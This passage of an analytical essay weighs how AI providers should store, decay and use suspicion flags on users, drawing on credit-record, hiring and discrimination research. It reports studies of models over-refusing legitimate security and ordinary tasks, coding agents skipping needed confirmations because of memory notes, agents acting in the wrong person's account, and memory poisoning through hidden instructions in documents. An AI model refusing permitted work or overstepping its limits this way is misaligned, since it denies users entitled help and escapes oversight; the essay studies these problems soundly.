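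An example shows when the second effect outweighs the first. Suppose full access to an agent is worth 10 units a week to a user, and access with a flag is worth 4. The user would gain 100 units from one act of misuse, which the provider would always detect, and expects to need the agent for another 100 weeks.

If flags are permanent, a user loses 6 units a week for 100 weeks after the first misuse, or 600 in all, which is more than enough to deter it. But a user who already has a permanent flag loses nothing by misusing the agent again, unless the provider adds a further penalty.

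Now suppose a flag expires after 20 weeks without further misuse. A first misuse loses the user 120 units, which is still more than the 100 it brings. A flagged user who misuses the agent again restarts the 20 weeks and loses 6 units for each week already served. After 17 weeks, that loss is 102 units, so another misuse would lose the user more than it brings. Once the flag expires, the user again has the full 120 units to lose. The expiring flag deters first offenses as well as the permanent one did, and it also deters some repeat offenses.

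The result reverses if a user gains 300 units from misuse. The permanent flag still deters it, but the 20-week flag doesn't. Forgetting therefore improves behavior only if the shorter penalty still outweighs the gain from misuse for most people. Users must also care about their future access, since someone who plans to leave next week has little to lose under either rule. If users differ, the provider has to compare the harm from the additional first offenses under a shorter flag with the harm from the repeat offenses it prevents.

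Most flagged users in the million-user example were harmless, so an end date on their records doesn't improve their behavior. It does stop a mistaken flag from counting against these users indefinitely.

### When bankruptcies left American credit files

US law makes credit bureaus stop reporting a bankruptcy after ten years. The date doesn't depend on anything the person has just done, so Musto could separate the effect of the bankruptcy flag from changes in people's lives. The main data, from the credit bureau Experian, covered 44,353 people with flags and 20,000 without them between 1994 and 1997. Musto measured how each person's credit score changed over a year, then compared the people who lost their flags that year with those who didn't.

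Losing the flag helped people most when the rest of their file was good. Those whose scores had been between the 40th and 50th percentiles moved up by about 19 percentile points. Lenders responded quickly, and total credit card limits in a slightly broader group with relatively high scores rose by about $1,800 more than the usual trend. People in the bottom tenth gained almost nothing, presumably because their files contained many other negative entries.

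The improvement didn't last, and Musto calls the later results "market efficiency in reverse." In a smaller set of monthly data, the boost to scores was gone within a year, and by 18 months the scores were lower than the original ones predicted. In the main data, people whose flags had been removed owed about $8,200 more by September 1997 than their earlier scores and debts predicted, and they were more likely to be at least 30 days late on a payment.

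Musto's comparison accounted for the scores people had while their flags were visible, so the later trouble probably came from the extra credit they received afterward. These findings therefore don't show that everyone with an old bankruptcy was still a bad risk. When an agent's flags disappear, some people who regain full access will likewise misuse it, and they may do more harm than they could have with restricted access. Musto's study counted missed payments but not what the new credit was worth to people who repaid it, so it can't show whether the ten-year limit was a mistake overall.

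The limit also applies only to the bureaus. A bank with its own record of a customer's bankruptcy may go on using that record. A similar rule for AI would stop providers from sharing old flags on users but let each provider keep its own.

### Who paid for Chile's clean slate

In February 2012, Chile made credit bureaus stop reporting defaults for about 2.8 million people, or 21% of its adults. The law covered anyone whose recorded defaults as of December 2011 came to no more than 2.5 million pesos, roughly $5,000. According to press reports, it was meant to help people the 2010 earthquake had pushed into financial trouble. Banks could still see defaults on bank loans, but no longer defaults to other lenders, such as department stores.

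To see how the deletion affected everyone else, Liberman and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to predict who would default, first with the deleted records and then without them. The difference between the two predictions showed how much the deletion changed each borrower's apparent risk. Predicted risk fell by 32% on average for people with defaults and rose by 29% for people without them, although nothing about the second group had changed.

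Compared with people whose predicted risk hardly changed, those who now looked safer borrowed 11.8% more, and those who now looked riskier borrowed 6.4% less. The riskier-looking group was much larger, so total borrowing across the two groups fell by 3.5%, or about $40 million in six months. The typical interest rate on small loans rose from 26% to almost 35% within a year, while rates on large loans stayed about the same.

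The people who lost most were poorer people with clean records who borrowed small amounts. They resembled the people the law helped in almost every way except that they hadn't defaulted. An earlier draft of the study, *The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information* (2018), estimated that borrowing fell by 4.2% among people with lower incomes. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* (Fulford and Nagypál, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion about a 2017 purge of public records from American credit reports. Its model implies that people without such a record lost more of what distinguished them from others.

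Chile erased recent defaults along with old ones, which probably made the damage worse. If a record carries little information, removing it should hardly affect anyone else. *The Effects of Deleting Medical Debt from Consumer Credit Reports* found no harm to others when medical debts under $500 were removed from American credit reports. People who had owed them gained no better access to credit, and even larger medical debts barely predicted default.

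The Chilean study also measures only part of what a clean slate does. Liberman and colleagues describe their estimates as the cost of providing other benefits, such as insurance against the lasting effects of bad luck. A country might reasonably decide this insurance is worth a 3.5% drop in borrowing. But the cost fell largely on people who had paid their debts and were not much better off than those who hadn't.

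### When employers could no longer ask

The most troubling evidence against forgetting comes from hiring. "Ban the box" laws forbid employers to ask about criminal convictions on a job application, though they can still check later. Supporters hoped the laws would especially help Black men, because they are more likely than white men to have a record.

To test this, Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 online job applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, some before the laws took effect and some after. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name, and randomly varied whether the applicant had a felony conviction. Some employers had never asked about convictions, so Agan and Starr could use them to separate the effect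 of the laws from other changes over the same months.

Employers that asked about criminal records were 63% more likely to call an applicant without a record than one with a record. But at the companies that had to remove the question, white applicants went from receiving 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants to receiving 43% more. A 2016 draft, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, had put the second figure at 45%.

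The draft also reports that Black applicants without a record received far fewer callbacks than before, while white applicants with a record received more. This fits Aigner and Cain's formula, in which an employer without individual information relies on group averages. The draft cites an estimate that 25% of Black Americans have a felony conviction, compared with 6% of everyone else. An employer who knew only these figures would raise the estimated chance of a conviction from 0% to 25% for a Black man with a clean record and lower it from 100% to about 6% for a white man with a conviction.

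Agan and Starr conclude that employers were relying on an exaggerated idea of the difference in conviction rates, because callbacks changed more than the real difference would justify.

The field experiment measured callbacks, not jobs, and later studies of employment are less alarming. Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, found no systematic link between the laws and employment among men with little education, whatever their race. They suspect that the laws are hard to enforce and that many employers were already willing to hire people with records. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* re-examined an earlier finding that the laws had reduced employment among minority men. After correcting errors in the dates and coverage of the laws, it still found the reduction in one national survey but not in another. It is therefore uncertain how much the laws reduced employment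 among Black men. The field experiment remains good evidence that employers guess about criminal records when they can't ask about them.

### Whether an agent without flags would guess too

An agent could repeat the employers' mistake if it still tried to screen people and could see a trait it associated with danger. Deleting the engineer's flag removes neither condition. The agent may still see the language she writes in, the hours she works and a profile that includes her age and personality. If her provider deleted the flag but kept the profile, the agent would be much like an employer who can't ask about convictions but can read the name on the application.

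Providers can control what the decision-maker sees, which lawmakers couldn't do with employers. They can withhold the profile from any decision about whether a request is dangerous. They can also test for guessing as Agan and Starr did, by sending the same requests from fictitious users who differ only in name or language, with flags switched on and then off.

Hiding personal traits would not solve the whole problem, because the request itself also places people in a group. Suppose 10,000 users ask for version lists, and 500 of them have flags. Flagged users have an 8.3% chance of being dangerous, while unflagged users have about a 0.01% chance, since the monitor catches most dangerous users. About 42 of the 10,000 are therefore dangerous, or 0.4%. This is below the 2% threshold for asking a question, so an agent that couldn't see the flags would write the scripts.

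If 3,000 of the 10,000 have flags, about 2.5% of the whole group, or 250 people, are dangerous. The agent should then question all 10,000, including the 7,000 with clean records, who would be in the same position as the Chileans who had paid their debts. This happens whenever flagged users make up more than about a quarter of the people who make a given kind of request. Flags are most concentrated in security work, so a policy meant to help the engineer might burden her colleagues.

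A provider could reduce this problem by erasing flags but keeping evidence in users' favor, such as the engineer's eight ordinary work sessions or her manager's instructions. But if most honest users have a favorable history, the agent may start to treat a missing history as a bad sign, and newcomers will have to accept worse treatment until they build a good record, as they do in Friedman and Resnick's model.

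### How long a flag should last

A flag that loses its force gradually avoids some of these costs, because the agent keeps the information while it is most useful. One simple rule gives it a half-life, which is the time in which the extra suspicion falls by half:

p(t) = b + (p₀ − b) × 2^(−t/h)

Here p(t) is the estimated probability that the user is dangerous t days after the flag, p₀ is the probability on the first day, b is the base rate and h is the half-life. Suppose the half-life is 30 days. With a base rate of 0.1% and a starting probability of 8.3%, the engineer's flag would fade as follows if nothing new happened:

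| Days since the flag | Probability that she is dangerous | Best response to the version-list request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | Ask what it is for |
| 7 | 7.0% | Ask what it is for |
| 30 | 4.2% | Ask what it is for |
| 60 | 2.1% | Ask what it is for |
| 90 | 1.1% | Write the script |

The questions would stop after about 64 days. After a stronger flag, the agent's treatment of her would become milder in stages. If evidence of a break-in had raised the probability to 50%, the agent would refuse her request for the first 26 days, ask questions until about day 142 and then treat her normally.

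The half-life should depend on how quickly the flag stops predicting harm. A provider could estimate this by comparing how many users with month-old flags and how many with year-old flags later cause harm. Old flags may still be useful, since *Bad Credit, No Problem?* found that bankruptcy flags still predicted trouble with credit after the law had hidden them.

Warnings of serious violence need to last longer than flags for ambiguous coding requests, so a single half-life for every kind of danger would be a mistake. About eight months passed between OpenAI's ban on the Tumbler Ridge account and the attack. With a 30-day half-life, a flag that started at 8.3% would have fallen to 0.13% by then, barely above the figure for a stranger.

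Deterrence may also require a longer period than accuracy does. In the earlier example, a flag had to last at least 17 weeks to outweigh the gain from misuse, but under the decay rule the questions stop after nine. The provider can resolve this conflict by basing the flag's length on whether users know about it. A hidden memory entry deters nobody, so it should last only as long as it remains predictive. An announced suspension can reasonably last longer, at least for proven misuse. A patient attacker can wait for a published end date, but the delay may give a defender time to fix the flaw.

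Kasneci and Kasneci propose "minimal, reviewable, and revocable persistence" as the safest default for AI memory. They worry that a passing interaction can become "silently authoritative" when a system stores it and later treats it as established fact. They want systems to attach a source and a time limit to each entry, and to verify stale entries before relying on them for important actions. Their paper is a perspective piece without experiments, and they don't specify how long the time limit should be. They still want systems to keep some safety information from one step to the next, because attackers can spread a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests.

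A minimal entry for the engineer would record that she asked for an exploit, when she asked, and that she gave no purpose. It would leave out the guess that she wants to attack systems. The entry must keep the date of her request, because if a background process rewrites its summary of her every week and redates it, the suspicion will never appear more than a week old.

If the entry were reviewable, someone could check it against the original conversation and see that she had asked about her own company's network. Revocation matters even more, because her job requires her to ask for exploits regularly. If she asks once a month and each request restarts the flag's decay, a flag with a 30-day half-life will never fade away. Once she has shown her manager's instructions, the provider should remove the flag instead of waiting for it to expire, and keep a note of her explanation so that next month's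 request doesn't create a new flag.

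## How accurately memory separates dangerous users from harmless ones

The engineer's job requires her to ask for exploits, so she may well get a second flag before the first expires. How much the second flag should count against her depends on why the monitor flagged her the first time.

In the example of a million users, a user with one flag had an 8.3% chance of being dangerous. Suppose the monitor's errors are independent, so that a harmless user with one false alarm is no more likely than any other harmless user to get another. A second check would then flag 810 of the 900 dangerous users but only about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. About 89% of users with two flags would be dangerous, which is enough to justify refusing the engineer's request and nearly enough to justify closing her account.

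The result is very different if the errors have a common cause. In an earlier variation, 5,000 of the flagged users worked in security, and only 50 of those were dangerous. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of the harmless security workers again, because their work hasn't changed, but only 1% of the other harmless users.

| Users | Flagged once | Share dangerous | Flagged twice | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
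| Security workers | 5,000 | 1.0% | 4,500 | 1.0% |
| Everyone else | 5,890 | 14.4% | 815 | 93.8% |
| All flagged users | 10,890 | 8.3% | 5,315 | 15.2% |

A second flag makes a user almost certain to be dangerous, unless the user works in security, in which case it doesn't change the probability. A provider that ignored occupation would estimate a 15.2% chance of danger for everyone with two flags, which is much too high for security workers and much too low for everyone else. The number of flags is therefore a poor guide unless the provider also knows what caused them.

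### Why the same harmless people keep setting off alarms

Defenders and attackers use the same vocabulary. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but three language models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers as refusals. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. The rate reached 43.8% for requests about making systems harder to attack and was zero for requests about reading logs.

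The refusals also clustered by subject. Campbell and colleagues found the ten most similar requests to each request. The models had refused 32.7% of these neighbors when they had refused the original request, but only 12.3% when they had answered it. Someone who does the same kind of work every week will therefore tend to keep meeting the same mistaken refusals.

An agent's refusal and a separate monitor's flag aren't independent either. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), monitors caught a larger share of the requests a model refused than of those it answered. The rate of false alarms also depended on whose messages the monitors checked. Monitors set to flag 1% of one collection of ordinary messages flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of another. At a 3.6% false alarm rate, a first flag in the million-user example would mean only a 2.4% chance that the user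 is dangerous.

Telling a model that a request is authorized may not prevent a refusal. In the competition data, the models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorization, such as by saying that the student was on the defending team, but only 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed these statements and kept the tasks the same, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Students may have mentioned authorization mainly when a request was sensitive, but that wouldn't explain this drop. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate claims of authorization with attackers, who often make them falsely.

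This weakens the earlier calculations' assumption that a convincing explanation is strong evidence in the engineer's favor. Her manager's written instructions could still be strong evidence if the agent can check them. A sentence anyone could type is weak evidence at best, but hardly a reason to trust her less. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle authorization better.

Campbell and colleagues studied only security work, but the same problem could easily arise in other professions where someone has one innocent reason for dozens of alarming requests. A doctor in a poison unit asks about fatal doses because patients take them. A crime novelist may spend a year asking how a character could hide a body.

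Looking at several sessions together helps catch people who split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces. The detector built in *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026), which pools a user's sessions, found 75% of simulated attackers, compared with 44.6% for one that judged each session separately. The test set contained roughly equal numbers of attackers and harmless users. Few ordinary users are attackers, so a much larger share of the alarms would be false among them.

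Detectors that add up risk over a single conversation can also raise false alarms. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested several versions on about 1,000 ordinary conversations. Two versions raised no false alarms, but a third flagged 11.6% or 20.0% of the conversations, depending on which test data the researchers used to set its threshold.

### When an irrelevant detail changes the answer

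A flag at least concerns something the user did, but agents can also react to personal details irrelevant to the request. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested this with AgentHarm, a set of 176 agent tasks, each with a malicious and a harmless version. Eight models attempted the tasks under three conditions. In the first, they had no information about the user. In the second, a short biography described the user as a project coordinator who likes books and movies and sometimes travels. The third added one sentence to that biography: "I have a mental health condition."

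Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of the harmless tasks without a biography, 38.1% with the ordinary one and 46.0% with the added sentence. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 19.3%, 27.8% and 32.4%. Some other models hardly ever refused a harmless task under any condition. The table shows the results without a biography and with the added sentence for four of the models.

| Model | Harmless tasks refused | Malicious tasks refused |
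|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% → 46.0% | 94.3% → 95.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% → 32.4% | 88.6% → 92.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0% → 1.1% | 35.2% → 43.2% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.6% → 0.0% | 47.7% → 61.9% |

Opus already refused nearly all the malicious tasks, so almost all its additional refusals were of harmless ones. The gap between its refusal rates for malicious and harmless tasks shrank from about 66 percentage points to about 49, meaning it became worse at telling them apart. DeepSeek's gap grew from about 47 points to about 62 because the biography made a much too permissive model more cautious. The biography can't have helped DeepSeek recognize malice, because the same one accompanied the malicious and harmless versions of every task.

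Yildirim describes the effects as modest. The ordinary biography raised refusals of harmless tasks by 10.2 points for Opus and 8.5 for Haiku, and both increases remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Adding the sentence about mental health raised refusals by another 8.0 and 4.5 points, but neither increase remained significant after the correction. The strangest finding, that a model can refuse more harmless tasks after learning that a user coordinates projects and likes movies, is therefore also the best supported.

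The study also doesn't show that stigma caused the additional refusals. Yildirim suggests that they may have been a protective response to a vulnerable person, that a keyword may have triggered a separate safety system, or that the extra text may have changed how the models weighed their instructions. The study put the biography in the prompt, whereas a real agent might retrieve such a fact from memory or never retrieve it.

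To test whether any health disclosure would have the same effect, Yildirim gave three of the models versions that mentioned a chronic health condition or a physical disability. On the harmless tasks, only the mental health sentence reliably lowered performance scores, in DeepSeek 3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This suggests that mental health may be a special case, but the evidence is weak. The same two drops were not significant after correction in the main analysis, which covered eight models instead of three. The follow-up also left out Opus and Haiku, the models whose refusals of harmless tasks had risen most.

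Anthropic has since released newer models, and later studies of related questions have had mixed results. *Please Reach Out* (2026) found that models tended to recommend professional help less often when users had earlier talked about depression or anxiety. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) found no refusals in 450 responses, whether or not users mentioned their sexual orientation, although at least one answer relied on generalizations about gay men. In an example from *EmoRSS* (2026), Qwen3-8B wrote a piece of fiction after a neutral introduction but refused the same request after an emotional one. None of these studies repeats Yildirim's comparison, so it is unclear how current agents would do on it.

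Irrelevant details about users have affected models' refusals for years. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) found that GPT-3.5, an older model, refused requests at different rates depending on the user's stated age, gender, ethnicity and favorite sports team. The model appeared to infer users' politics from the team they supported.

### Group averages that no longer matter

People make a related mistake. In experiments with 5,138 participants, psychologists tested whether people would ignore a group average once they knew the only fact that mattered. In one scenario, a charity chooses its guests solely by whether they are doctors or nurses, and usually invites doctors. Men are more likely to be doctors, so if we don't know their professions, a man is more likely than a woman to be invited. But once we know that someone is a doctor, gender makes no difference.

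Participants still let gender affect their judgments. On a seven-point scale, they rated a male doctor's chance of an invitation at 6.2 on average and a female doctor's at 4.4. The psychologists called this error base rate intrusion and found it for race, nationality and age as well. Participants also made a similar mistake about metal and plastic spoons, so prejudice can't be the whole explanation. The gap between the doctors nearly disappeared when the psychologists described each person as a distinct individual while also removing the statements about how men and women differ in profession and about who would get more invitations.

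The engineer's exploit request matters only because it bears on why she might want a version list. If the agent has verified that she needs the list to install an update, the average danger of people who ask for exploits is no longer relevant. An agent that still hesitated would be treating her as the participants treated the female doctor.

No published study appears to have given language models this exact test. The closest is probably *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), which examined conversations where users never stated their gender, race or similar traits but mentioned things that people associate with a particular group. These mentions shifted the models' internal representation of the user toward that group. But when the models were asked directly about the user, their answers named the group at most 2% of the time. A provider therefore can't rule out a hidden stereotype just by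 asking its agent about the engineer.

### Profiles that contain guesses

A stored profile can also mislead an agent if a model made up part of it. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) measured how readily models invent facts about people. Twelve models received three facts about each of 150 fictional users, such as a job, a hobby and a pet. They completed six tasks for every user, including choosing a birthday gift, writing a recommendation letter and describing the user's home. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted 143,616 claims about the users from the responses and judged whether the three facts supported them.

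Between 35% and 49% of each model's claims were unsupported, with an average of 41.6%. Most of these had no basis at all, and the rest relied on a stereotype. One model concluded that a software engineer's apartment must have a modern, functional design. A human who labeled 400 claims without seeing the judge's labels agreed with the judge 95% of the time about whether a claim was acceptable or went too far.

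The 42% figure doesn't measure how much of what assistants remember is invented, because an unsupported claim may be true and several of the tasks practically required invention. Nobody can describe a stranger's home from three facts about their work and pets, and that task produced unsupported claims 58% of the time, compared with 27% for choosing a gift. When the researchers only asked the models to list what they could infer, the judge rejected less than 5% of the answers. Dash and colleagues likewise found that only 9% of real ChatGPT memory entries were weakly supported or unsupported.

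The risk to the engineer depends on whether her agent's note records what she asked for or guesses why she asked. Recording that she requested an exploit is like listing known facts. Guessing her reason is closer to guessing what causes a user the most stress, a task on which 40% of the claims were unsupported. Even OpenAI's safety summaries, which are supposed to stick to facts, scored only 4.34 out of 5 for factuality.

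Once a guess is in memory, it may stay there. In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues had each model update a profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's stored inferences grew from about 18 to 125, and it removed only 0.4% of its entries per round. The pilot covered just two fictional users, and its instructions told the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message contradicted them, so some growth was inevitable. But GPT-5.5 also kept the entry "urban professional lifestyle" after the user described visiting a big city for the first time, even though the instructions allowed it to correct the mistake.

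Refusing to answer may not help users either. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) studied agents with memory in conversations with simulated users. When a user declined to discuss a personal trait, the agent's next guess tended to shift toward the more sensitive possibilities. Real people may behave differently, but the result suggests that an engineer's silence about a confidential project could make an agent more suspicious of her, even if her employer requires that silence.

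Sun and colleagues found that models were moderately good at ranking their own answers by how much of each was invented, but that their overall estimates were unreliable. Qwen3-8B's estimate that 13% of its claims were unsupported was the lowest self-estimate of any model, while the judge's figure for it, 49%, was the highest. Across the twelve models, lower self-estimates tended to go with higher rates of invention, though twelve models are too few to establish a general pattern.

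### Memories that make an agent too trusting

The mistakes described so far mostly burden harmless users, but memory can also help dangerous ones. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, gave five language models the same harmful requests with and without memories of a user's ordinary life, drawn from long fictional conversations about routines, hobbies, work and plans. Five memory systems each selected three memories to accompany a request, and none of the memories was false or malicious.

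On average, the models complied with more harmful requests when they had memories, whichever memory system they used. GPT-4o-mini had the smallest increase, from 23.1% to 26.8% with one of the systems. DeepSeek V3.2 had the largest, from 9.0% to 30.9%. Relative increases ranged from 15.8% to 243.7%.

Guo and colleagues call this intent legitimation, because the memories suggest an innocent reason for the request. In one of their examples, an agent that remembers a user's hiking trips treats a dangerous question about fire as a question about campfires. To test this explanation, they added harmless conversations about a single theme, such as illness or money trouble. Compliance rose mainly for harmful requests related to that theme, so the extra text alone didn't cause the increase.

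This seems to conflict with Yildirim's finding that a biography made most models refuse more malicious tasks. One possible explanation is that the memory systems picked out memories that resembled the request, which can supply an excuse, while Yildirim's biography had nothing to do with the tasks. The two experiments also aren't directly comparable, because Guo and colleagues studied conversations and Yildirim studied agents that could carry out tasks.

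The finding complicates the case for keeping evidence in a user's favor. The engineer's eight ordinary work sessions are a good reason to trust her, but an attacker could build a similar history by asking for help with routine server maintenance for a few weeks. A later request for an exploit might look like more of the same work. Good conduct is most informative when it is hard to fake, and asking an agent for ordinary scripts takes almost no effort.

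Memory causes errors in both directions in newer models too. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), simulated users told coding agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agents wrote notes about this, and the researchers loaded the notes into new sessions with far more serious tasks. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped a necessary check less than 1% of the time. With the notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the kind of task.

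In another experiment, users complained that someone's careless praise had let a serious mistake through. Notes from these conversations made the agents far too critical. With the notes, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%, and the newer Claude Fable 5 did so in 54%.

Both errors arose partly because the notes left out the circumstances. Of 599 notes about skipping confirmation, 93% were broader than what the user had said. On single-action tasks, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions 4 to 20 times as often with notes as with full transcripts. On batch tasks, however, using transcripts could be as harmful as using notes, so rereading the original conversation wouldn't always prevent the mistake.

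The engineer's entry has the same defect as Liang and colleagues' notes, because it omits her question about her own company's network. However, Liang and colleagues didn't measure suspicion of users.

### Records that belong to someone else

An accurate description of past conduct is misleading if it describes another person. If a colleague borrows the engineer's account, his requests become part of her record. Even the behavioral fingerprints that *You Are Not My Teammate* (2026) tested on 100 gaming accounts only identify accounts that deserve a closer look. Agents that use one memory for several people can also confuse them. In *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026), some agents acted in another person's account, which never happened in 500 runs without memory. An outsider can also plant a false entry, for instance by giving the user a document with a hidden instruction that looks as if the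 user had typed it. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) examines this attack.

### Which grounds for suspicion the evidence supports

Proven misconduct is the strongest of the three grounds for suspicion, because the agent has little to guess and investigators will usually have checked who was using the account. But the evidence that past offenders are more likely to offend again, such as the estimate for people with burglary convictions, comes mainly from ordinary crime. The studies of AI systems don't test whether people who have misused an agent are also more likely to do it again.

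Ambiguous conduct is weaker grounds for distrust, and it gets weaker the more harmless people do the same thing. A request for an exploit is much weaker evidence when it comes from a security engineer than from someone with no apparent reason to want one. More requests of the same kind add little evidence, but a different kind of request can add a lot if ordinary work wouldn't explain it.

The evidence is weakest for judging a user by resemblance to other users. A pattern could be accurate if a provider has tested it on known intruders and on many harmless people. The colleague who works at night may match such a pattern, but that doesn't mean an agent's own impression of him is as reliable as a tested pattern. In the experiments, agents reacted to a sports team, an emotional introduction and an ordinary biography, although there is no evidence that any of these predicts harm.

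No published study appears to have followed users whom an AI system flagged on any of the three grounds to find out how many later did harm. The studies above measure refusals, false claims or success at catching simulated attackers. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which proposes a way to detect signs of psychological risk in chatbots' replies, warns against using its detections to judge particular users.

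A provider could begin to fill this gap with its own records. After following 1,000 flagged security workers, it would expect about 83 to prove dangerous if the general figure of 8.3% applied to them, but only about 10 if the true figure for their profession was 1%. The difference would show up even if the provider detected only half of the harm.

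## How distrust can produce the evidence that seems to confirm it

Following flagged users to see how many do harm is a fair test of a monitor only if the agent's own caution doesn't affect the result. That caution can affect it in two ways. If the agent is going to refuse the engineer anyway, she has little reason to verify who she is or explain her work, so the agent's distrust becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy and she turns into the kind of unknown user it was wary of. Alternatively, she may be as open and harmless as ever, but the agent turns her away and so never gets the evidence that would correct its mistaken view of her, which economists call a learning trap.

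If a provider checks its suspicions by looking again at the users it turned away, it will find that it was wrong if it is in a learning trap, but that it was right if its distrust made the suspicion come true.

### When a low opinion makes itself true

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, imagine an employer who assigns workers to either an easy job or a demanding, better-paid one. Only qualified workers can do the demanding job well, and qualifying is harder for some than for others. Workers decide whether to qualify before they meet the employer, who sees only which of two groups they belong to and a noisy signal, such as a test score. The two groups start out identical, unlike in Phelps's model, where they differed from the start in their averages or in how well tests measured them.

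Let π be the share of a group that the employer believes to be qualified. The lower π is, the higher the standard s\*(π) that the employer sets, because a middling score is then more likely to come from an unqualified worker. The standard in turn determines how much a worker gains by qualifying:

β(s) = ω[Fᵤ(s) − F_q(s)]

Here ω is the value of the demanding job to the worker, and Fᵤ(s) and F_q(s) are the probabilities that an unqualified and a qualified worker score no higher than s. The difference in brackets is the amount by which qualifying raises a worker's chance of getting the job. It is small if the standard is so low that nearly everyone passes, or so high that hardly anyone does. Workers qualify if their cost is no more than β(s). If G(c) is the share of workers whose cost is c or less, the employer's belief confirms itself when

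π = G(β(s\*(π))).

The employer sets a standard based on the share of workers expected to qualify, and that standard leads exactly that share to do so. When the equation has several solutions, two identical groups can end up at different ones, and the employer's belief about each group will be accurate.

The simplest version of the model has a test with three results: pass, fail and unclear. Suppose qualified workers pass 40% of the time, unqualified workers fail 80% of the time, and all other results are unclear. The employer gains 1 unit by giving the demanding job to a qualified worker and loses 3 by giving it to an unqualified one, so it needs to be at least 75% sure that a worker is qualified before assigning the job. The job is worth 1 unit to a worker, and workers' costs of qualifying are spread evenly between 0 and 1 unit.

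| | Employer expects 80% to be qualified | Employer expects 40% to be qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a worker with an unclear result is qualified | 92% | 67% |
| Employer's response to an unclear result | Gives the job | Withholds the job |
| Chance of the job for a qualified worker | 100% | 40% |
| Chance of the job for an unqualified worker | 20% | 0% |
| Gain from qualifying | 0.8 | 0.4 |
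| Share of workers who qualify | 80% | 40% |
| Employer's average gain per worker | 0.68 | 0.16 |

Both outcomes are stable. An employer who starts with any belief above 50% will soon find that 80% of the workers are qualified, and one who starts below 50% will find that 40% are. The pessimistic outcome is worse for both the workers and the employer, but nothing in the employer's files reveals a mistake.

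An agent's user could qualify by verifying her identity, registering an employer and attaching written instructions. The provider can then safely help her with more kinds of request, because it can check their purpose and knows whom to hold responsible. Suppose this takes the engineer an hour. The hour is well spent if the agent then gives her the benefit of the doubt on ambiguous requests, but wasted if it still refuses anything that resembles an attack. When most flagged users expect to be refused anyway and so don't verify themselves, the provider sees only that few of them do, which seems to justify the flags.

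Users could learn from experience not to explain their requests. In the cyber defense competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, models refused requests that mentioned authorization more often than requests that didn't. A student who noticed this would do better to stop explaining that the work was authorized.

A user can also leave more easily than an applicant who needs a job. In the million-user example, if questions and delays drive away four in five of the harmless flagged users while the dangerous ones stay, the dangerous share of flagged users rises from 8.3% to 31%. That is above the 27.5% threshold at which refusing a request became better than asking about it. The agent would then have an accurate statistic that supports harsher treatment, although no user had become more dangerous. If the dangerous users also left, perhaps to open new accounts, the share would rise less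 or even fall.

The comparison with workers is limited because Coate and Loury's workers end up less able to do the job, whereas an agent's refusal to write a script won't make the engineer start attacking servers. Distrust usually changes how much the provider knows about its users and which users stay.

A provider can also escape the pessimistic outcome more easily than the employers in Coate and Loury's model. No single employer there can end it by being more generous, because workers don't know which employer they will meet. A large provider sets the standard for all its users, and they know whose standard it is. Coate and Loury observe that a single employer with its own workforce could still fall into the same pattern if it mistook the pattern's effects for a lack of ability, but would try different standards if it understood the situation.

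### Cashiers and their managers

It is hard to show that distrust changes how people behave, because people who are distrusted often differ from others in other ways. *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) studied about 200 new cashiers in 34 stores of a French supermarket chain, where the effect of distrust could be separated from those differences. Of these cashiers, 28% had names that suggested North African or sub-Saharan African origin. A computer program set the shifts, so the same cashier worked under different managers on different days and could not choose between them.

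The researchers gave the managers an implicit association test, which measures how readily a person links North African names with words for incompetence. They then compared how minority cashiers' work changed under more biased managers with how other cashiers' work changed. For each standard deviation of additional bias, minority cashiers, relative to the others:

- were absent about 1 percentage point more often, when the average absence rate was 1.6%;
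- worked 3.3 fewer minutes beyond their scheduled hours;
- scanned 0.28 fewer items a minute, when the average was 18.5;
- took 1.2 seconds longer between customers, when the average was about 29 seconds.

Each effect is modest, but they add up. Minority cashiers ranked at the 53rd percentile of performance on average, but at the 79th on days with unbiased managers. Glover and colleagues estimate that the managers' bias lowered minority cashiers' pay by 2.5%, mainly because the cashiers worked less.

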